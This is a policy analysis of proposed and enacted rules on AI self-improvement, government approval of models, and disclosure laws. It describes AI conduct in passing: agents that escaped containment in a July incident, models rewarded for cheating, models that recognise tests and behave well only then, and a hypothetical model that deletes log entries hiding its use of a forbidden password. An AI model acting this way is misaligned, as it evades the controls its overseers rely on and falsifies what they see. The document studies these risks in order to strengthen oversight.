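Anthropic's safety policy already has a rule of this kind. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses a threshold when progress is at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

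The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2. If informed people can't agree whether one company has crossed its own threshold, a prosecutor could hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had.

A company's own past is also a strange baseline for a law. Suppose one laboratory's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, while a rival's has always risen by 25. The first laboratory has doubled its pace but is still improving more slowly than its rival.

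The company also holds the data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. A statute that relied on company reports alone would invite more reports that don't support their conclusions. Better tests may not settle the matter either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Experiments that compare work with and without AI have become difficult to run because many programmers now refuse to work without it.

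The figure would be much more useful as a trigger for inspection or a temporary delay, where a false alarm does less harm than in a criminal case. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced the month after the July incident, would help collect the evidence without limiting anything. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, evaluators could request internal figures that include how much work AI completes without human review, and federal tests would check directly whether a model can do AI research by itself. Congress could also obtain evidence itself, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

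### Bans, computing budgets and waiting periods

The proposals that would actually limit self-improvement are mostly very new, and none is in force as law.

| Proposal | Status | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's narrow bill | An idea without a text, as of November 11, 2026 | Ban on self-improvement |
| Amodei's speed limit | Proposed November 30, 2026; Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version | Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |
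| Altman and Brockman's cap | Proposed November 30, 2026 | Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |
| California's AB 1 | Introduced December 7, 2026 | Assessing and addressing self-improvement before internal use or release |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced December 7, 2026 | State limits on computing power for research and on models that automate it |

Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" (short for recursive self-improvement) the day after METR's assessment appeared. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that bill gives little guidance. As Reason notes, it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If the skinny bill copied its wording about systems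 that "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, it would be just as broad. Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which had only been announced as of September 29, would also need a definition.

California's proposals rely more on regulators. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would make developers assess and address severe threats, including self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, customers and risk reduction, subject to independent verification. The same office could then cap the research share, set a minimum for risk reduction,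 and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research.

SB 27 has the advantage of regulating something an inspector can count, but a cap on research computing would have to be severe to offset the help from AI. In Cotra's simple model, halving the computing power for experiments slows discovery by only about 29%. To cancel a ninefold gain in labour, the state would have to cut that computing power to a ninth. Companies would also have a strong incentive to relabel experiments as risk reduction, and sometimes they would be partly right, because a better method of supervising a model often makes it more useful too.

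A blunter way to limit the hardware is to stop building new data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House on June 24, would do this, as would Sanders's bill from March. The House bill would not affect existing data centres, where the current acceleration is happening.

A federal proposal also threatens the California bills. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

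In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the suggested period as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could increase it substantially.

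The wait avoids most of the trouble over definitions. An inspector needs to know when training ended and what the company has used the model for since. The company can keep using its older models, which makes the rule bearable but also weakens it. Suppose the old model lets a company do research at twice the unaided speed, and the new one at three times. During a 90-day wait, the company does 180 days' worth of unaided research instead of the 270 the new model would have allowed. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 90 in 30 days, so the wait delays it by only a month. If the new model allowed ten times the unaided speed, the same wait would delay the company by 72 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model is a large improvement, which is when people most need time to examine it.

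Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. On the first set of numbers above, that would cause a delay of less than five days. Häggström calculates that even if research stopped completely during each wait, and an AI that nobody could stop were six more generations of models away, the policy would delay that AI by 84 days in total. Fourteen days is also short for testing. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment, which would fit inside a 90-day wait.

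A developer could get around the rule, whatever its length, by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic's version also exempts work on safety and security, and an agent that fixes a security hole in a training cluster may also make the cluster faster. The company's internal evaluators would have to read the usage logs to catch this.

Some other proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for research. Lorica is unconvinced, because public use may not reveal how a model would behave with access to a laboratory's research tools. The July incident supports that doubt, since the agents exploited internal services that customers would not see.

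Besides the 14 days, Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports.

### A cap measured by perplexity

On the day Amodei's plan appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

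Such a cap needs a scale, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability for each possible next piece. If the pieces that really came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that treats each word as one piece might read the first word of "The court upheld the ban" and then give "court" a probability of 1/8, "upheld" 1/4, "the" 1/2 and "ban" 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model scores 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1.

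Perplexity is inexpensive to measure and works on any text. It also improves predictably as developers add data and computing power, as Jared Kaplan helped to establish in a 2020 paper. But it is hard to convert into "how far AI exceeds human ability". In a 2022 experiment, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even a small version of GPT-3, a model that was not superhuman overall. Regulators would need other evidence to decide which perplexity corresponds to which danger.

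On December 4, Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included the company's own figures on the measure and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. This is clearly true of agents, since two models can predict text equally well while only one can work for days with a command line.

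Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. A developer could make a model put half of its probability on nonsense words. Every real word would get half its former probability, so the perplexity of the better model above would double from 2 to 4. Its ranking of the real words would not change, and anyone could recover the stronger model by filtering out the nonsense words. Keeping the test passage secret would not prevent this, so an inspector would need to examine the model as well as its score.

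Kaplan's remaining objection, the most serious for loss of control, is that a cap on perplexity would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's models were rewarded for cheating during reinforcement learning, the same kind of training that produced the July agents. Perplexity could still be useful as one warning sign among several, but it would be a poor limit on its own.

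### Why companies want a law first

Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. The reason is commercial. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. The laboratories could solve this by all agreeing to wait, but American competition law makes that risky because an agreement among rivals to hold back a better product looks a lot like a cartel.

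Companies can be sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development even if they haven't signed one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, since rivals may reach the same opinion separately. An explicit promise to wait if the others wait would be much stronger evidence, and plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

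AI companies that agreed on a pace of development might violate antitrust law even if their motive was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that question to Congress. The AI companies would be making a similar argument about the dangers of competition.

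Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of that work. Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's pauses needed nobody's permission because each company acted alone, and companies can also share many safety methods without restricting output. Amodei's request makes more sense for an agreement to limit the speed of development, which would be harder to defend without a waiver.

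The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found in November that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for talks about pace could easily cover talks about prices or keeping out smaller competitors, and the companies would decide what counted as safety. Guidance is easier to withdraw if they abuse it, but it would only indicate what the government intends to prosecute and would not stop customers from suing, as they did in September.

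A law that imposed the wait would deal with both problems. The companies would not need an agreement with each other because they would be obeying the law, and they may lawfully lobby together for such a law.

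## Government approval before training, use or release

Under an approval rule, a developer cannot train, use or release a model until an authority has examined the evidence and agreed. A mandatory wait also gives people time to examine a new model, but it ends on a fixed date whatever they find. Approval is stricter than a duty to disclose, which lets a company release a model the same day it publishes alarming test results. Unlike a ban, it allows the model to go ahead if the evidence is good enough.

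As of December 4, 2026, no US federal law requires a developer to get approval for a model. Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing bill now before the Senate as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach, so it would change less than it might seem to. In 2023, a Senate framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office proposed licensing companies that build models like GPT-4, provided they kept up testing, risk management and incident reporting. Most of the 2026 proposals focus on individual models instead.

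### From application to decision

The developer submits a description of the model, its intended use, its test results and its safeguards. An evaluator repeats some of the tests, adds others that the developer has not seen, and reports to an authority. The authority then permits the activity, refuses it, or permits it with conditions. For example, it might let a developer offer a model that is very good at hacking only to vetted security companies, on the developer's own servers, for an initial six months.

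An approval covers only the version the evaluators saw, but developers often change their models, so the law needs a rule for when a change requires a new review. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by adding abilities after the main training run. A running total like this could also trigger new reviews, but it would miss changes that need hardly any computing power, such as giving an approved chatbot access to a command line.

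Two schemes can share this whole procedure and have opposite effects. The result depends on the stage at which a developer needs approval, on who has to prove what, and on what happens when the evidence does not settle the matter. Six proposals differ on these points, and none of them is law:

- Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.
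- The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft as of December 4. Its three sponsors had published an outline on November 19.
- Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, also on November 19, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reports. The original went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and Legisletter lists no action since.
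- Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16, 2026.
- The campaigners at the Future of Life Institute published their own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on December 4.

| Proposal | What it requires | Who tests | Who has to prove the case | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Presumably the developer | Presumably no release |
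| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators | The developer must meet standards; the Commerce Secretary must decide to block | Depends on how the government writes the standards |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Presumably the government | Presumably release |
| S. 2938 | Taking part in federal tests before deployment outside the company | Energy Department and third parties | Nobody | Release |
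| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluations | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce Department, in court | Release |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Tests before use or deployment, and a ban on the most dangerous systems | Independent testers | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |

### Why release is too late

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the MONITOR Act would not have required OpenAI to seek approval for the July prototype, which the company never planned to release. The deployment ban in S. 2938 would not have required it either, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. The bill's testing program covers a developer that starts a training run above 10²⁶ operations, so the Energy Department could demand the weights before deployment. But the developer could keep running the model while officials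 examined it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the July attack, was already on sale. If the law had required approval before release, evaluators would presumably have examined the model with its customer safeguards on. OpenAI had left those safeguards off for the test, so the evaluators' findings would have been a poor guide to what the model did in July.

The SAFE AI Act and the Future of Life Institute's proposal would both require tests before internal use, as ARI and its allies asked the Senate to do in September. This is an improvement, but the July runs were themselves tests, and a rule cannot require test results before anyone may test the model. The first approval therefore has to rest on the strength of the container, the protection of the weights, what the training will reward, and the abilities that the developer predicts from smaller models. Once the model exists, tests inside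 the approved container can support an application for ordinary internal use, and the record of that use can support an application for release.

Developers start too many runs for officials to approve each one. Officials would do better to approve an environment together with the most capable kind of model that may run in it, and to require a new application when either changes. British law takes roughly this approach to genetically modified microbes, requiring a laboratory to get official consent before it begins the most hazardous classes of work, but not before each experiment.

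Requiring government approval of the environment might not have prevented the July escape, since even the maker of OpenAI's package service did not know about the service's flaws. But if OpenAI had also been required to report when the first copies reached the internet in May, an official could have suspended the approval then.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models gain capabilities or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research, though that reading depends heavily on the word "meaningful".

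### Who has to persuade whom

Under Anthropic's draft, the government must win in court to stop a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that evaluators who find a catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The risk must involve at least $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The department then takes its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government may suspend the model.

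The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

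The threshold's exact figures matter less in practice than they seem to, because nobody can forecast a model's harm precisely enough to distinguish 49 deaths from 51. TechSpot mocks the threshold because $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would fall below it, but California's SB 53 uses nearly the same figures. The bigger problem is that the damage from a loss of control is hard to predict. After July, the department could easily have shown that OpenAI's prototype had evaded its controls, but it would have struggled to show that the next escape might cause a billion dollars in damage.

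The burden of proof can matter more than the quality of the tests. Suppose evaluators test 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The tests flag 8 of the dangerous models and 19 of the 190 safe ones, so only 8 of the 27 flagged models, or about 30%, are dangerous.

- If the government must show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it loses every case that rests on the tests alone, and all 10 dangerous models stay in use.
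- If the developer must pass the tests, 2 dangerous models get through and the authority holds back 19 safe ones.

The second outcome is easier to correct, because the developers of the 19 safe models can do more work and apply again. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* recommended that the developer bear the burden of proving a system suitable for release.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering nearly the reverse of Anthropic's arrangement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block certain unsafe models and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Nobody had published the bill's text as of September 14. The same judge might hear the same arguments under either rule, but under the Senate version the model would normally stay off the market while the case was pending.

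Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved after the June export order against Fable 5. A hearing is a good protection against such orders, but it could take place a few days after a suspension rather than before. Hashim does say the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

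S. 2938 would require developers to take part in tests before deploying a model but would not require them to pass, according to Legisletter's summary. A developer whose model failed every test could still release it, unless Congress acted on a permanent plan that the Energy Department would have to submit within 360 days. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

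### When the evidence settles nothing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because of a staff shortage, the developer could release the model as if CAISI had approved it.

Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and without her persistence the law would have allowed its sale. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no new drug could be sold without the FDA's approval.

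Emergency powers are not a substitute for prior approval. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities in response to an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that is "present or impending". An official who merely doubted a developer's evidence could not act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for letting officials see a lot but act only on large events.

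The evidence will often be inconclusive. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, for example, showed that the company had not made its case, but not that the models were dangerous. Always granting permission in such cases would make government review pointless, while always refusing it would keep useful models from people for years.

When an assessment is inconclusive, the best response is usually a limited permission, with fewer users, fewer tools and an expiry date. This does not work for publishing a model's weights, because publication cannot be undone. The government should refuse approval for any irreversible step if the result is inconclusive.

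### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its safety equipment is enough, not just list it.

For controllability, the central claim might be that, during a stated use, people will notice if the model exceeds its permitted limits and can stop every copy before it does serious harm. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, sets out several ways to argue that an AI system is safe. Three of them apply here: that the model is unable to defeat the controls, that the controls would hold even if it tried, and that it is trustworthy enough not to try.

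The simplest argument a developer can make is that its model is unable to escape, but this argument is becoming unavailable to developers of the strongest models. After GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the Zero Energy network, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model lacks the skill to escape an ordinary network. The argument is also unreliable for weaker models, as GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the July escape showed.

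An argument based on the strength of the controls is more promising, because an inspector can repeat the drills and attacks that support it, but it covers only the escape routes somebody thought of. An evaluator should ask which assumptions would invalidate the argument if they were false, and what would alert the developer to each failure. In June, for example, nothing would have alerted OpenAI to a flaw in its package service.

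Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three to establish because most of the evidence is the model's behavior in tests, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published alongside the model) described an inconclusive outside evaluation. Apollo Research found no egregious misbehavior in preliminary tests, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developer's) without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

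A little arithmetic shows why this is so damaging. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of ordinary situations, recognises a share r of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Then:

measured rate = (1 − r) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Evaluators will then measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. Evaluators could correct it if they knew what share of tests the model recognised, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the tests it remarks on gives only a minimum for that share.

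A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, just as a driver may notice a speed camera when already driving at the limit. Anthropic investigated this in 2025 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some experiments, the model then misbehaved more often. Recognition therefore probably accounted for part of its good behaviour, though suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways.

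Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, as Biyani and colleagues did in part of their shutdown experiment. They can also keep them secret from the developer, so that nobody trains on them. S. 2938 calls for blind and classified evaluations. These methods help, but a model that gets better at its work will presumably also get better at noticing when a company's files look fake. Another option is to monitor a small group of real users under a limited permission, which would provide evidence from situations nobody has staged. This would catch frequent misbehavior but miss rare, serious cases.

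For now, an authority should treat a clean record in behavioral tests as weak evidence that an AI system can be controlled, and rely more on controls that would work even if the test results were misleading.

### Expertise, capture and delay

Few people can judge such evidence. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time workers eleven weeks, for essentially one question at one company. If five companies each produced four major models a year, a similar effort on each model would require about 12 full-time evaluators. If every model raised ten such questions, the work would require 120. That would still be a small federal agency, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs well over 2,000 people, but it would be hard to find 120 people with the right skills whom the laboratories would not hire away for several times the salary.

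The bills do not make this easier. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that under the July text the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge without a particular process or confirmation, and that the bill never mentions CAISI. Demand for evaluators is also rising before any bill has passed. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

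One reply is to license private evaluators. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, argues that the government cannot simply run the tests itself because "the tests don't exist yet". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* expects competition to produce good evaluators, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent one and the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of any that did shoddy work. By contrast, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that under Anthropic's draft, which does not require evaluators to have a licence, they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

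Both predictions are reasonable, because competition rewards businesses that give customers what they want. Under Anthropic's draft, the customer is the laboratory, which may pay its evaluators as long as this does not affect their independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies on similar terms to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed, although they too had reputations to lose.

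A licence helps, and so would the yearly report on evaluators' independence that the July version of the FRONTIER Act requires from Congress's auditors. It would be better still if the regulator assigned the evaluator and paid it from a fund that all developers contribute to. Using government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, avoids having developers pay their own evaluators, though people who work inside a company for years may come to share its views.

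Approval can also favor large companies because a safety case costs about the same to write whether the model earns $100 million or $10 billion, which makes it a heavier burden for a new competitor. A high threshold for coverage solves most of this problem, and a regulator could also publish sample safety cases for smaller firms to adapt.

Critics object to delay partly because useful models would arrive late. Drug regulation suggests that delays can be reduced. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews became considerably faster. Evaluators could also start work during training instead of waiting for a finished model. A deadline is sensible too, as long as a missed deadline sends the case to a more senior official and does not automatically release the model.

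Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until July 2028. The government's power to issue emergency orders, however, would start almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes that power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Until mid-2028, the Act would therefore mostly just let the government react to dangerous models. Congress could shorten the gap by using OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety commitments as temporary binding rules while CAISI writes better ones.

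Even a well-staffed regulator will approve some models that turn out to be dangerous. Legal scholar Daniel Ho and two colleagues wrote that testing before deployment cannot find every risk on its own, and Ho urged Congress to combine it with reports of harmful events, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The SAFE AI Act adds another safeguard by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Without liability, a company might treat approval as the end of its responsibility and stop looking for problems.

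## How transparency duties relate to control rules

A regulator that has approved a model still depends on the developer to notice when something goes wrong and report it. Most of the law enacted so far on loss of control consists of duties to disclose and report. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

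### What the laws require

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must also publish a report with each new model it releases.

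The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. A developer that did no assessments would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably violate its own framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use.

New York passed a stricter bill in 2025 and then softened it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. The final version has no outside audits or whistleblower protection and has lower fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law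 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. It also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which could be the most important difference because the department might demand details that California leaves to the company.

Illinois's law keeps requirements that New York dropped. Developers will have to report incidents to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, and publish redacted reports of annual independent audits, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

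The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet these duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Enacted, in force from January 1, 2027 | Enacted, in force from January 1, 2027 | Act in force; code voluntary |
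| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None | Yes | Through the EU's general whistleblower directive |
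| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

A company fined 3% of a $50 billion turnover would owe $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the company's response. But the term covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes an engineer who maintains servers and notices a strange log. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group.

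California's general whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous before anyone has broken one. New York's general labor law also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, so the gap in the RAISE Act's whistleblower protections matters less than it appears to. Illinois adds confidential channels for employees with safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

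### Promises and minimum standards

The state laws make a company keep its promises but let it decide what to promise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The Illinois audits have the same limit because they check each company against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had fully followed a bad plan.

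Because SB 53 holds developers to their own published plans, it can penalize the more careful company. If one developer promises to monitor every internal agent and misses 1% of them, it has violated the law. Another that promises to "consider monitoring where appropriate" and monitors none probably hasn't. A developer can also weaken its plan at any time and has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so people outside the company may not know about the change until then.

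The one real minimum standard in SB 53 is that a developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. This helps enforcement because a company that describes its containment in detail gives a prosecutor claims to check against the facts. However, a developer can meet this standard even if its model is dangerous, as long as it is honest about the model.

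The EU comes closest to setting a minimum level of safety. It requires every developer covered by its law to mitigate systemic risk, whatever the developer has promised. Signatories of the code must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model that exceeds that level. The company sets this limit itself, but the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can reject its reasoning. None of these laws requires a model to pass a controllability test, such as a maximum time to halt every copy.

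### One finding under each law

Suppose a developer uses one of its released models internally to write code. An engineer finds that for three weeks the model has been deleting the lines in its activity log that recorded its use of a password it was not supposed to have. Nobody was testing the model, and so far it has harmed no one.

In California, the developer has to decide whether the deception shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If it does, the deception is a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. That deadline falls 36 days after the first deletion. The office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. If the developer decides that the risk has not materially increased, the finding appears only in the next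 summary of internal-use assessments, and only if somebody has assessed it.

New York and Illinois follow California's definitions closely, so the outcome there would presumably depend on the same judgment, with a shorter deadline. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor could also notice that the developer had not handled the finding as it promised in its framework.

The EU's binding duty to report serious incidents probably would not apply, because the EU defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, for example to people's health, property or critical infrastructure. Under the code, the developer would have to update its report to the AI Office if the finding materially undermined its earlier argument that the risk was acceptable. The AI Office might also consider the use of the password a serious cybersecurity breach, which the code requires developers to report within five days.

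| Law | Who must hear | How soon after discovery | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if the developer finds materially increased risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Review the report and pass it on |
| SB 53, if it does not | The same office, in a summary of any assessment | Up to about three months on the usual schedule | Read it |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027, if the risk condition holds | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Make rules and enforce the act's duties |
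| SB 315, from January 2027, if the risk condition holds | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | The attorney general may sue over violations |
| EU AI Act | Probably nobody, as there is no serious harm | No deadline | The Commission may demand information, test the model, and restrict or withdraw it |
| EU code, for signatories | AI Office, if the finding undermines the risk assessment | Within a reasonable time; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The same as under the act |

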